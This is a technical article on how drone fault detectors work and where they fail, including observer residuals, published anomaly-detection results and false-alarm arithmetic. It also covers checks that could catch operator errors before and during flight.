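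Field tests should begin only when the simulated fault has a fix and the pilot has a safe way to end the test. The tests need repeating, as the take-off bug showed, preferably with pilots who don't know which failure is coming. Changes to the autonomous software, the flight controller or the transmitter's switches can invalidate earlier results, so the company should repeat the critical tests after each change. It should also write a new specification for anything unexpected that happens in flight, even if the pilot recovered and nothing broke.

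## How automated detection finds sensor and hardware faults

Testing cannot produce every fault, so engineers also write software that checks sensor readings during flight, or logs afterwards, for signs of a fault. These detectors can find a failing motor or a stuck barometer. They usually miss a wrong command, because many of them compare the drone's behavior with the commands from the pilot or autopilot, and a drone that carries out a wrong command passes that check.

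### Limits, models and learned patterns

*UAV-SEAD* (Kabaoglu and Sariel, 2026) describes three families of detection methods. One family, knowledge-based methods, uses conditions written by an expert, the simplest of which is a fixed limit. For example, a correlation of more than 30% between the throttle and the magnetic field suggests compass interference. PX4's *Flight Review v2* (2026), which processes uploaded flight logs, has five checks of this general kind, for motor failure, GPS interference, low battery voltage, estimator failure and loss of the radio link.

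Limits on sensor readings are easy to understand and need little computing power, but they can't catch a wrong value that falls within them. If a drone has climbed to 30 metres but its barometer still shows 20, no sensible height limit will reveal the error.

Model-based methods can reveal a sensor fault by predicting what the sensor should report and examining the residual, the difference between the reading and the prediction. This requires a good model of the aircraft, and Kabaoglu and Sariel point out that models of small drones are often incomplete. Data-driven methods learn what normal or faulty flight looks like from flight logs instead of using equations, but they need many logs.

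### Why a wrong command leaves no residual

A simple linear model shows how a residual works. Let x be the drone's state at step k, u the command and y the sensor reading:

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k)

y(k) = C·x(k)

A describes how the state develops without a command, B how a command changes it, and C which parts of it the sensor measures. An observer is a copy of this model that runs in software during the flight. It receives the same commands as the drone, and after each reading it corrects its estimate, x̂, by a multiple L of the residual r:

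r(k) = y(k) − C·x̂(k)

x̂(k+1) = A·x̂(k) + B·u(k) + L·r(k)

Subtracting the observer's equation from the drone's gives the error in the estimate, e = x − x̂:

e(k+1) = (A − L·C)·e(k)

The command term, B·u, appears in both equations, so it cancels. With a suitable L, the error and the residual shrink to zero whatever the pilot commands. A sensor fault changes y but not the prediction, so its effect stays in the residual.

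Suppose a drone is hovering at 20 metres when it receives a command to climb at 2 metres a second for 5 seconds. Leaving out the correction for now (L = 0), the three possible cases are:

| Case | Real height | Predicted height | Barometer | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended climb, barometer works | 30 m | 30 m | 30 m | 0 m |
| Intended climb, barometer stuck | 30 m | 30 m | 20 m | 10 m |
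| Climb ordered by mistake, barometer works | 30 m | 30 m | 30 m | 0 m |

The intended climb and the mistaken one give identical numbers. They differ only in what the pilot meant, which no sensor measures.

The example assumes that the model is accurate, the observer starts at the right height, there is no wind, and the observer receives the same command the pilot sent. It also assumes that the drone climbs as ordered despite its stuck barometer. A flight controller that relied on that barometer alone might keep adding thrust because the height reading would not change.

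Some human errors break these assumptions and can be detected. If a crew overloads the drone and it climbs at 1.5 metres a second instead of 2, the residual reaches 2.5 metres after 5 seconds. A command that the drone doesn't carry out, like the mode switches in the Notre Dame team's tests, can also leave a residual, provided the observer uses the pilot's command and not the autopilot's target. Residuals can therefore reveal mistakes in preparing the aircraft and failures to carry out the pilot's commands, but they can't reveal that a command was wrong if the drone carried it out.

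PX4's filter predicts movement from the inertial sensors instead of the commands, but the result is the same. When a drone climbs by mistake, the accelerometers and the barometer both measure the climb correctly, so they agree.

### How a sensor fault can hide

The correction L keeps small modelling errors from building up, but it also pulls the estimate towards a faulty sensor. For the height example, with one step per second and a sensor error f, the residual follows

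r(k+1) = (1 − L)·r(k) + f(k+1) − f(k)

Only changes in the sensor's error add to the residual. With L = 0.2, the residual from the stuck barometer after 5 seconds is 6.7 metres instead of 10 metres, but it is still easy to detect.

A slow drift is harder to detect. If the barometer drifts by 5 centimetres a second, the residual settles at 0.05 / 0.2, or 25 centimetres. After 200 seconds the barometer is wrong by 10 metres, the estimate is wrong by almost as much, and an alarm set at 1 metre has not gone off. Reducing L to 0.02 would trigger the alarm in less than half a minute, but the estimate would then recover more slowly from a gust or a modelling error. A second height sensor that doesn't drift in the same way is a better check.

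An estimator can also reject a correct reading. Kabaoglu and Sariel describe a flight in which the thrust changed abruptly and the distance sensor showed the drone's height changing with it. The estimated height stayed the same because the filter had treated the real change as an outlier. To find the error, an analyst had to compare the thrust, the distance reading and the estimate.

### What pilots asked about in 2022

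ArduPilot can log more than 1,400 streams of data, so anyone who wants to build a learned detector must first decide which failures to look for. For the RESAM study in 2022, Al Islam and colleagues started with the failure types in ArduPilot's manual and then searched the forums for others. They sorted 36 posts that fitted none of the manual's types into six new groups. The full list covers 211 issues:

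| Fault type | Issues |
|---|---|
| Mechanical failure | 43 |
| Excessive vibration | 41 |
| Compass interference | 24 |
| Power problems | 16 |
| Tuning errors | 16 |
| GPS failures | 13 |
| Failsafe errors | 13 |
| Compass failures | 12 |
| Inertial navigation problems | 7 |
| Barometer failures | 6 |
| Voltage sensor calibration | 5 |
| Estimator switching, logging, disarming | 4 each |
| Radio controller | 3 |

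The list has no category for wrong commands, but it does include other problems caused by people, mostly classified by part. Operators usually do the tuning and voltage calibration, which together account for 21 issues, or 10%. The mechanical failures include loose propellers, heavy payloads and poor weight distribution, and whoever assembled or loaded the drone must have caused some of these.

That absence doesn't show that wrong commands are rare, because none of the search terms referred to a pilot's action. The posts also came from a forum category for log analysis, and a pilot who remembers pressing the wrong switch has no reason to post there.

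Al Islam and colleagues then built detectors for vibration, attitude problems and compass interference. They used autoencoders, neural networks that compress a stretch of data and try to reconstruct it. A network trained only on normal flights reconstructs normal data well and unfamiliar data badly. The researchers therefore flagged as an anomaly any reconstruction error larger than the largest one in the training data.

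On logs from the forums, the learned detectors had an average F1 score of 0.81, against 0.57 for fixed limits. The gap was largest for one horizontal vibration measurement, where the documented limit of 30 m/s² caught only 15% of the anomalies. This suggests that learning helps, but also that the limit was too high for those drones. A lower limit might have closed part of the gap. About half of the test logs contained an anomaly, far more than a company would expect in ordinary flying.

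### High scores in simulation

*Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (Tan, Minn and colleagues, 2025) describes RADD, a detector that combines written rules with learned patterns. RADD divides a mission into five phases, such as take-off and landing, because a throttle value that is normal in one phase may indicate a fault in another. A program found most of the 44 rules by searching logs of normal flights for relationships that nearly always held. Five learned models also label each row of the log as normal or anomalous. RADD raises an alarm if the drone breaks a rule or most of the models label the row anomalous.

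The researchers tested RADD on simulated ArduPilot flights with six sets of faults:

| Simulated fault | Rows detected |
|---|---|
| Wind too strong to finish the mission | 99.40% |
| Weaker but disruptive wind | 96.93% |
| Actuator reduced to 70% of its capacity | 68.08% |
| Roll reading stuck at its maximum | 100% |
| Barometer status stuck at 0 | 100% |
| Engine failure and crash | 98.64% |

The paper's summary gives the plain average of the six tests, 93.84%. That average doesn't show the weak result for the actuator, which is arguably the most useful test because the drone was still flying and someone could have acted on a warning.

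The perfect scores came from faults that were easy to detect. The roll reading was stuck at π radians, which would mean the drone was flying upside down. The barometer fault was a status value of 0, and a single rule requiring a value of 1 caught every row, while the learned models alone caught 2.52%. A barometer that kept reporting a believable height, as in the climb example, would be harder to catch.

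RADD wrongly flagged 2.33% of the rows from fault-free flights, though another table in the paper gives 2.92%. That set had only 278 rows, so either figure represents fewer than ten. RADD also needed about 1.3 seconds to check one row on a small computer of the kind a drone can carry, so it could not keep up with a log that gains a row every second. One of its five models took nearly all of that time, and a developer could replace that model.

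The written rules also helped people understand the alarms. When Tan and colleagues showed anomalous flights to 20 computer science students, 18 identified the problem using RADD's explanations, and 3 did so using the raw data.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator covers a limited range of conditions and that faults from human error "remain beyond our reach". One RADD rule, based on trials with real DJI drones, treats a delay of more than 2 seconds between a command and the drone's response as an anomaly. This rule would not flag a wrong command that the drone obeyed promptly.

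### Lower scores on real flights

In February 2026, Kabaoglu and Sariel released UAV-SEAD, a collection of 1,396 logs from real PX4 flights, totaling more than 52 hours. The logs contain no injected faults. Experts compared the plotted readings and marked 4.84% of the flight time as anomalous. They sorted the anomalies into four classes: mechanical and electrical, altitude, global position (mainly GPS), and external position (calculated by another device, for example from camera images). Another 141 flights looked abnormal but fit none of the classes.

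The drones flew mostly indoors, so external position problems account for half of the anomalous time, and only about four and a half hours of flight include GPS data. A company that surveys fields would need to add its own outdoor logs.

*AeroTSBoost* (Wei, Li and colleagues, May 2026) reports new results on 1,389 of these logs. Its program cuts each flight into overlapping 9.6-second windows and calculates 18 statistics, such as the average, the range and the change from start to finish, for each of 87 data channels. A set of decision trees then learns from the experts' labels which combinations of these statistics indicate an anomaly.

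These are its results on flights it had not trained on. The ranking score is the area under the precision–recall curve. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of windows that are anomalous, which was 7% over the whole collection. The event score is an F1 score that counts an alarm as correct if it overlaps a real anomaly.

| Anomaly | Average number of test events | Ranking score | Event score |
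|---|---|---|---|
| All | – | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| External position | 29 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Mechanical and electrical | 6 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Global position | 10 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Altitude | 15 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The low score on altitude faults matters because a false height can make a drone stop its motors in mid-air, as happened at Pendleton. The scores for each class are rough because each class has so few events. The event scores are also best cases, since the researchers used the test answers to set the alarm threshold. The program would need changes before it could run in flight, because it fills gaps in the data with readings from both before and after each gap.

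An autoencoder of the same general type as RESAM's scored only 0.22 overall. This is consistent with the 2022 result, which compared autoencoders against fixed limits. Wei and colleagues' trees learned from labelled anomalies, while an autoencoder learns only what is normal. Even a version of their program that used a few basic statistics scored 0.63, so the labels probably helped more than the choice of statistics.

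Control and motor data contributed most to the trees' decisions, about a third of the total. Wei and colleagues explain that in detectable failures, the drone's response often doesn't match the command. A learned detector that depends on this mismatch can miss faults that don't produce one, just as a residual-based detector can.

Unsafe flying can also look normal. Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025), in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, simulated more than 5,000 flights around obstacles and built a detector for erratic changes in the planned path. On average, the first warning came about 46 seconds before the drone was within a metre of an obstacle. But 11% to 36% of the unsafe states had no significant sign of erratic planning beforehand. Such a detector would miss a drone flying steadily towards a wall, whether the path came from software or from a pilot's wrong waypoint.

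### Why injected faults are easier to find

Most fault datasets contain faults that researchers caused on purpose, because natural ones are rare and dangerous to wait for. *ALFA*, a widely used 2019 dataset, contains 47 real flights of fixed-wing aircraft with engine failures and stuck control surfaces. Wei and colleagues' method had a ranking score of 0.93 on ALFA, compared with 0.64 on the natural anomalies in UAV-SEAD.

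Injection is only one possible reason for the gap. The aircraft and the faults were different, and 18% of ALFA's windows were anomalous, which raises the score that even random guessing would get. Still, there are several ways in which injected faults can make a detector look better than it is:

- The researcher chooses the size of the fault, and large ones are easier to find. RADD's results show how quickly detection falls when the drone can still fly.
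- The faults arrive separately. According to *ALFA* (2019), each of its processed flights has at most one, whereas a real drone can have a weak battery, a bad compass and a gusty day together.
- The fault may coincide with something irrelevant, such as a certain part of the mission. *Quantum Machine Learning for Cyber-Physical Anomaly Detection in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2026) found that each fault type in a simulated dataset called TLM:UAV occurs in only one or two stretches of time. If a researcher shuffles the rows before dividing them into training and test data, near-identical neighbours end up on both sides, and the detector can score well by recognizing the moment instead of the fault.
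- Laboratory recordings leave out much of the real world. *Unsupervised Maneuver-Aware Acoustic Fault Detection for Autonomous Drones* (2026) used the sound of drones with cut propellers, recorded in a room without echoes. Outdoor noise went in afterwards.

A large number of samples doesn't solve these problems. *A Machine Learning Framework for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Severity Prediction* (2026) used 580,200 one-second samples of a simulated six-rotor drone with broken blades. Each 30-second simulation supplied about 2,900 overlapping samples, so the full set came from only about 200 simulated flights.

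Real flights with deliberate damage are a better test, but there are few of them. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) used a set of 18 flights, 12 with a chipped blade, and warns against relying too much on single figures. Even if a detector found the damage in all 12 flights, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate for such faults would be 22% (1 − 0.05^(1/12)).

### No labels for wrong commands

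Kabaoglu and Sariel compare UAV-SEAD with ten other datasets, which cover faults in motors, propellers, sensors and navigation. None of these datasets marks when an operator gave a wrong command. Two include "remote control" faults, but these are failures of the radio control rather than operator mistakes. UAV-SEAD's mechanical class includes bad calibration and excessive payloads, so the data probably contains some human errors labeled as mechanical faults.

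The PX4 project suggests that researchers train detectors on the results of Flight Review's five automatic checks, none of which covers operator error. A detector trained on those labels would at best learn to reproduce the checks, so it would also miss operator error.

The nearest thing to an operator label is a rating for a whole flight. *MAVLink Settings*, an older guide to the flight planning and monitoring program QGroundControl, lists both "Crashed (Pilot Error)" and "Crashed (Software or Hardware Issue)". QGroundControl's current guide, *PX4 Log Transfer*, lists only "Crashed". PX4's *Statistical Flight Log Analysis* describes a large public collection of logs available for machine learning, and the older ratings could help a researcher find candidate flights in it. But the uploader chose the rating, perhaps without knowing the cause of the crash, and the rating doesn't show when the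 error happened.

UAV-SEAD's annotators could plot the pilot's stick movements from a flight log, but to label a command as wrong, they would also have needed to know what the pilot was trying to do. A mission plan or a short interview after each flight could show what the pilot intended.

### False alarms when faults are rare

A detector can perform well in a test and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, because most real flights have no fault. If p is the share of cases with a fault, d the share of faults that the detector finds, and f the share of fault-free cases that it flags, then

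share of alarms that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

All three figures must use the same unit. Tan and colleagues count rows of a log, Wei and colleagues count windows and events, and *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026), which searches for logic flaws in autopilots, counts whole logs. A false-alarm rate of 2% therefore means something very different in each study.

RADD's 2.33% would be a low rate if it meant 2 flights in 100. But if the log gains one row a second, a 20-minute flight has 1,200 rows and about 28 of them trigger a false alarm. If 1 row in 1,000 is really faulty, the share of flagged rows that are real is

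0.001 × 0.9384 / (0.001 × 0.9384 + 0.999 × 0.0233) = 3.9%

Tan and colleagues found that most of the false alarms were isolated rows, so requiring several consecutive flagged rows before raising an alarm would remove many of them. It would also delay real alarms and might miss brief faults. The published rates don't apply to a detector with this extra condition.

The log analyser in *Mission (Im)Possible* can be judged flight by flight. On 25 logs with a flaw and 25 without, it found 19 of the flaws and raised 3 false alarms when it had a description of the suspected flaw. Without the description it found 18 and raised 11 false alarms. Suppose a company flies 10,000 times and 1 flight in 100 has such a flaw:

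| | Flaws found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a description of the flaw | 76 | 1,188 | 6% |
| Without a description | 72 | 4,356 | 1.6% |

In the balanced test, 86% of the alarms with a description were real. The calculation is rough because 3 false alarms in 25 logs is compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate of about 3% to 31%. But the description clearly helped, and a hazard analysis can provide one. An engineer whose fault tree includes a false height reading can search for that pattern rather than for anything unusual.

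A detector that warns pilots in flight has to do far better. In an example requirement from Al Islam and colleagues, the detector must raise an alert within 3 seconds, find 90% of faults, and be correct in 90% of its alerts. If 1 flight in 1,000 has a fault, the detector may raise a false alarm on only about 1 fault-free flight in 10,000. To demonstrate that rate, a company would need about 30,000 fault-free flights without a false alarm, by the 3/n rule for tests without a failure. UAV-SEAD has 900 normal flights, so a detector with no false alarms on any of them would show only that its false-alarm rate is below about 1 flight in 300.

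Al Islam and colleagues suggest that detectors used to check logs after a flight should find 99% of possible anomalies, even if that means more false alarms. An engineer can dismiss a false alarm in a log in a few minutes. During a flight, a false alarm can distract the pilot, and if the detector can land the drone by itself, it can bring a healthy aircraft down on a road. A company should run a new detector on its logs and count the false alarms per flight before connecting it to a failsafe.

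## Checks that can catch operator errors

If a drone correctly carries out a wrong command, software can catch the error only by comparing the flight with something other than the command, such as a limit, the current flight mode or the approved plan.

Much of the research on drone dependability concerns faults in the machine and its communication links. *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (Zhang, Furqan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 458 papers and found that network disconnection was the most common threat, with 330 mentions. The survey also had categories for hardware and software faults, but none for operator error. Its search terms concerned networks and computing, so it probably missed many studies of pilots.

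### What a checker has to know

Operator errors differ in how much a checker must know to catch them:

| Operator error | What the checker must know | Example | Feasible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible setting | The limits | Nobody has entered the battery's capacity | Software blocks take-off until the value is in range |
| Valid command in the wrong state | The current mode and stick positions | The pilot selects Stabilized mode with the throttle down | An alert about the stick before the pilot switches |
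| Valid command that departs from the plan | The plan | A wrong digit sends the drone to the next field | Software compares each new waypoint with the approved area |
| Missing or late response | A deadline | The pilot does not steer a drifting drone | A timer starts when the drone loses position hold |
| Wrong goal or unusable data | The purpose of the mission | The camera points the wrong way on a mapping flight | Software checks the angle of a sample picture |

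The same wrong setting can require a different check depending on where the error began. Suppose an operator sets a return height of 30 metres on a site with a 45-metre crane. A limit check accepts the setting because 30 metres is a normal height. A plan check catches it if the approved plan says 60 metres. But if the planner also wrote 30, the plan check will accept the error, and only a check against an obstacle map can reveal it.

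### Before take-off

Strict checks are best done while the drone is on the ground, when software can safely refuse to proceed. At SAIL 4, the UK CAA's *OSO 5* already requires a company to have a strategy for detecting and managing hazardous failures, and the part covering single failures must include pre-flight checks. A company can add the operator's settings to these checks.

Some valid settings are dangerous. CHIRP's *The perils of unintentional BVLOS* (beyond visual line of sight) reproduces an American report from a pilot who was inspecting a power line. The pilot started home with 32% of the battery left, misjudged which way the drone was facing and lost sight of it. At 20%, the drone began to descend automatically, which the pilot had not known it would do. The pilot pressed return-to-home, but the drone kept descending and hit a tree about 520 metres from the launch point.

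A limit check would have accepted the 20% setting because the company had chosen 20% as its minimum. A more useful pre-flight screen would have shown the pilot a written warning that the drone would land wherever it was when the battery reached 20%.

Checking each setting separately also misses bad combinations. *RisConFix* deals with settings that are each within the recommended range but together make a drone oscillate, lose thrust or crash. *RouthSearch* (2025) found a similar problem in the gains, the constants that determine how strongly the control loops react. In ArduPilot's Brake mode, certain gains made the controller unstable, so it could never stop the drone, which circled endlessly.

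No company can test every combination of settings, because even fifteen settings with five possible values each have about 30 billion combinations (5¹⁵). *RisConFix* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore tries to repair bad configurations during the flight. Its program detects when a drone strays more than 10 metres from its route, loses thrust, stops moving or crashes. It then sends the type of problem, the current settings and their recommended ranges to a language model, which proposes new values. The program uploads them and tries again if the problem continues, up to five times.

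The researchers tested 1,421 bad configurations of ArduPilot in simulation:

| Model | Repaired | Share | Average attempts per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1,380 | 97% | 1.17 |
| Qwen | 1,171 | 82% | 2.91 |

These success rates are high, but the experiment compared the two models only with each other. Restoring the manufacturer's default values might have worked as well. The repair also starts late, since a drone that is 10 metres off its route may already have hit something. In one example, the model changed 15 settings at once, more than any pilot would have time to review in the air. A company could use the method more safely before take-off, by flying the proposed configuration in a simulator and having an engineer approve any repair.

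A fleet also needs a check that every drone holds the right file, because a crew can fail to send one, as happened at Orlando, or a correction can miss some drones. The ground software could calculate a checksum (a short code that changes if the file changes) for each approved file. Each drone would then return the checksum of the file in its memory, and the software would block the launch if any checksum was missing or wrong.

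The software must compare each drone's file with the approved version, because comparing the drones with each other would not reveal that all 500 hold yesterday's file. In a light show, every drone has its own path, so the software needs a separate code for each one. The same check can cover fence margins and failsafe settings, since Chambers and colleagues found that operators did not always set these consistently across a fleet. The check cannot show that the approved file is correct, so the crew also needs an independent measurement, such as using the drones' own GPS positions to confirm the centre of a show.

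### Modes, plans and deadlines in flight

A stick alert depends on the flight mode, because a lowered throttle is normal before take-off and dangerous just before a switch to Stabilized mode. It also needs a threshold. Suppose that the middle of the throttle's travel gives hover thrust and the top gives twice as much. If the stick is a fraction d of the way from the middle to the top, the drone will climb h metres in the first t seconds, ignoring air resistance, where

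d = 2h / (9.8 × t²)

To keep the climb below 10 metres in 5 seconds, the alert must sound when d reaches about 0.08. A threshold of 0.2 would catch a stick near the top but miss the small errors that the Notre Dame pilots tended to make.

A geofence is a simple plan check that catches any command that would take the drone across a boundary, no matter who gave it. However, the drone can still fly into a crane or go to the wrong house inside the boundary.

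Comparing the flight with the full plan is more precise. The mistaken climb from 20 to 30 metres left no residual, but it would appear as a 10-metre difference from a planned altitude of 20 metres. With a tolerance of 5 metres and a climb rate of 2 metres a second, the alarm would sound after 2.5 seconds.

*Digital Twins for Trust Building in Autonomous Drones through Dynamic Safety Evaluation* (Iqbal, Buhnova and Cioroaica, 2023) proposes that one drone share a model of its intended behaviour and another check whether its actual flight matches. The model includes safety rules that the researchers derive with STPA. They illustrated the idea with two cooperating drones, so it remains to be shown how well the check would catch a pilot's mistakes.

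Plan comparison has two weaknesses. First, if the height estimate is wrong, the drone can appear to be exactly on its planned path, so this check cannot replace a residual. Second, the crew on a search mission often changes its mind, and unless somebody updates the plan each time, the software will raise an alarm for every sensible change.

The software needs a deadline to detect a missing response from the pilot. At Wallsend's drift speed of 6.7 m/s, a pilot with 100 metres of clear space and a drone that brakes at 5 m/s² would have about 14 seconds to start steering. An alert after 3 seconds without a stick movement would leave about 11 seconds. If the pilot still does nothing, the software may have no good fallback, because a drone that cannot hold its position will also drift while it lands.

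The alert must reach the pilot by a route that still works. CHIRP describes a DJI Mavic 4 Pro on an 87-waypoint mission whose app froze when the pilot opened the map. The drone stopped in mid-air. The pilot could not change modes but recovered the drone with the return-to-home button on the controller. A warning inside the frozen app would have been useless, but a tone or vibration from separate hardware might have worked.

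Errors about the purpose of a mission are the hardest to check automatically. Software can confirm that the camera is recording, that pictures overlap and that files have the right names. These checks would have caught several of the problems after Hurricane Ian. But if the crew takes good pictures of the wrong bridge, someone who knows why the customer wanted the pictures has to catch the mistake.

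### Testing a command before the drone obeys it

Software can also check a command before carrying it out. The simplest check keeps the drone within its flight envelope, the range of speeds and loads it can safely withstand. The CAA's *OSO 18* calls for automatic protection that does this even when the remote pilot gives a wrong input. This requirement doesn't apply if the company shows that the pilot is not in the control loop.

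Airliners have had envelope protection for years. Airbus (2023) reports 89% fewer loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of airliners that have it. That figure comes from a manufacturer, and newer airliners differ from older ones in many other ways. Airbus also notes that some combinations of failures can make the protection unavailable. Envelope protection catches only some wrong commands, because a drone can fly into a building at a safe speed.

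*A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues, July 2026) goes further by treating everything the operator says, signals by hand or selects on a screen as a request that the drone may shorten or reject. The drone first pairs with one operator and turns to face them. Directions then follow the operator's point of view, so "go right" makes the drone move to its own left. This removes a common source of confusion and might have helped the power-line pilot while the drone was still in sight.

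A request passes through six stages:

1. The software interprets the request and calculates how confident it is in the interpretation.
2. It checks the planned movement against the terrain, other drones and the flight envelope, and checks that its position estimate and other data are good enough.
3. If the movement is unsafe, it shortens the path until it is safe, or rejects the request if no safe path exists.
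4. The drone carries out the approved movement.
5. The software keeps checking for danger while the drone moves.
6. The drone completes the movement or stops and holds its position, after which it can return to where it started.

In the paper's examples, each horizontal movement is at most 1 metre and each vertical one at most half a metre. Suppose the drone must stay at least 2 metres from a wall ahead and is 2.4 metres away. If the operator asked it to go forward 1 metre, the software would shorten the movement to 0.4 metres. If the drone were already at the limit, the software would reject the request.

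The model also keeps each movement within a sphere around a starting point, for example with a radius of 5 metres. The sphere would help if wind pushed the drone off course, but it does not limit the total distance, because the starting point moves with every new command. If the commands are for steps of 1 metre, a drone that follows them correctly would never reach the edge of the sphere, and 20 commands could take it 20 metres away.

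Nelson and colleagues built a prototype and tested it in a laboratory with a simple simulated drone. When they introduced obstacles, the software could halt or restrict a movement. They published no success rates or trial counts, so there is little published evidence for their conclusion that the system reliably interprets requests and executes them safely. They tested gesture recognition at close range in ideal conditions. The prototype recognized turn commands but did not carry them out, and it did not account for wind, GPS drift or radio delay.

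Even a finished version would miss some errors. An operator who says "left" but means "right" will get a safe movement in the wrong direction, although the short distance gives them a chance to correct it. The set of requests also doesn't include flight-mode changes, so the model would not have prevented the 734-foot flight.

### Monitoring the operator

Another approach is to look for signs that an operator is overloaded, tired or missing something. *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers using SR20 aircraft* summarizes earlier attempts to do this from pilots' brain signals. In one simulator study, a program distinguished four mental states in seven pilots with 75% accuracy. In another, with ten pilots, it distinguished three workload levels with 86% accuracy.

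If a program with 86% accuracy made one judgement a minute, it would be wrong about eight times an hour. *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit* (Hamann, van Klaren and colleagues, 2026) concludes that most fatigue research still consists of basic laboratory experiments, and that the measuring methods have limitations to overcome before they can be used in the cockpit. These results come from crewed aviation, so a drone company would also have to test whether they hold for an operator on the ground.

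Eye tracking is closer to practical use. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) asked 25 students, most with military training, to command a simulated mission with three drones. When a drone was destroyed or another important change occurred, a message or flashing box appeared on the relevant part of the screen only if the commander did not look there within 3 seconds.

The students scored better overall with the cues, but only those who had the cues in their second trial improved significantly, so practice may explain part of the gain. The cues made no significant difference to how quickly students decided what to do after an interruption. 88% of participants did not notice the cues, which makes the cues less likely to annoy people but makes it harder to tell how they helped.

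*Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (2026) instead uses a model to estimate where the operator is likely to look, and software that learns when highlighting an item on the screen would be useful. The example screen has 32 items to watch, eight for each of four drones.

Other researchers have tried to inform operators by touch. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave 18 people a vest that vibrated to show where other vehicles were approaching from. Participants reported better awareness and no higher workload with the vest than with screens alone, even when they used the vest with the screens off.

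They also reported lower awareness and higher workload when monitoring a drone than when monitoring a car. The drone scenario had 14 possible hazard positions and the car scenario had 8, which may account for some of the difference. The researchers measured awareness with a questionnaire that, according to earlier work they cite, is more closely linked to confidence than to accurate knowledge. The hazard in each trial came after about ten seconds, too soon for participants to get bored.

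Monitoring a pilot's attention can't catch every error. An eye tracker at Wallsend might have recorded that the pilot saw the error message, but it wouldn't have shown that he was about to respond with a command the drone couldn't carry out.

### The case against more checks

Every new check can raise false alarms. If a company installs 20 independent checks and each gives a false alarm on 2% of flights, about a third of flights will have at least one:

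1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%

Crews who see a false alarm every third flight will probably start to dismiss alarms without reading them. Making the alarms more striking can also cause problems, since several studies that Jei and colleagues cite found that very conspicuous cues annoyed people or made them perform worse. But people can miss alarms that are too quiet. At a carnival in Nottingham in 2024, a child landed a drone in the crowd while the remote pilot was talking to someone, and it cut another child's forehead. CHIRP suggests that the pilot may have missed the automatic landing sounds because the phone's volume was down.

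The best way to prevent an operator error is to remove the task that causes it, which also reduces the number of alarms the design needs. The Notre Dame team removed one such task when it redesigned take-off so that pilots no longer had to move the throttle.

People may also become careless because they expect the software to catch their mistakes. If a check catches a share c of errors, it still reduces the number that get through unless people start to make more than

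1 / (1 − c)

times as many errors. For a check that catches 90%, the error rate would have to rise tenfold to cancel the benefit. For one that catches only 50%, a doubling would be enough. A weak check is therefore more likely to do harm, especially if the company advertises it as protection. Crews can also carry the habit to a drone that has no such check, so they still need to practise without it.

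The strongest objection to these checks is that software may block a command the operator needs. The model by Nelson and colleagues blocks a movement when the drone's position estimate is too uncertain, which makes sense if nobody can see the drone but could be harmful if the operator can. For example, a rescue drone might lose GPS beside a cliff while in clear view of its operator. If the operator then tells it to move away from the rock, the software blocks the command because of the same fault that made it necessary. Blocking a switch to Stabilized mode when the throttle is low could do similar harm, because the pilot may need that mode when other sensors have failed.

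Software should usually block a command that fails a check when the drone is on the ground, but only warn the pilot when it is in the air. A warning such as "Throttle low: raise it before switching" gives the pilot useful information in a second or two. Asking for confirmation takes longer, and a drone at 10 m/s covers 20 metres in two seconds, so urgent commands should not require confirmation. The pilot also needs a way to override the software. The override should take a deliberate action, and the log should record it. If crews override the same check on most flights, the company should change either the check or the procedure.

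American regulators have faced a version of this dispute over Part 108, a proposed rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight. In a passage of the proposal quoted by DroneXL (2025), they argue that pilots' role is shrinking as the industry relies more on technology. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports objections that the simplified controls would rule out direct piloting and remove human intervention as a last safeguard. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026. Without a manual override, a wrongly rejected command could leave the operator with no way to save the drone, so relying on the software would require much stronger evidence that it rejects only unsafe commands.

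### A table for reviewing coverage

A reviewer can compare a company's checks with this table to find the failures that they leave uncovered.

| Type of failure | Do residuals reveal it? | Other check that might | Left to training, procedure or redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor stops or jumps | Usually | Comparison with a spare sensor | Practice in flying without that sensor |
| Sensor drifts slowly | Often not | A different type of sensor | Calibration and maintenance |
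| Motor or propeller damage | Often, if the drone responds differently | Vibration and sound checks | Inspection before flight |
| Missing or impossible setting | Only if it changes how the drone flies | Pre-flight limits | Safe default values |
| Bad combination of valid settings | Only after the drone becomes unstable | Simulation of the configuration | Approved configurations that crews cannot change |
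| Wrong file on some drones | No | Checksums of the approved files | A second person to approve the files |
| Valid command in the wrong mode | Usually not | Mode-specific stick alerts | Controls that make the mistake harmless |
| Command that departs from the plan | No | Geofence, comparison with the plan | A quick way to change the plan |
| Error in the plan itself | No | Obstacle map, independent measurements | Review by someone who did not write the plan |
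| Correct command that the software ignores | Yes, if the model uses the pilot's command | Comparison of commands with mode changes | Software repair and repeated tests |
| Missing or late response | No | Deadline and a separate alarm | Surprise exercises, more room around the flight |
| Wrong goal or unusable data | No | Sample pictures, file checks | Briefing with whoever needs the data |
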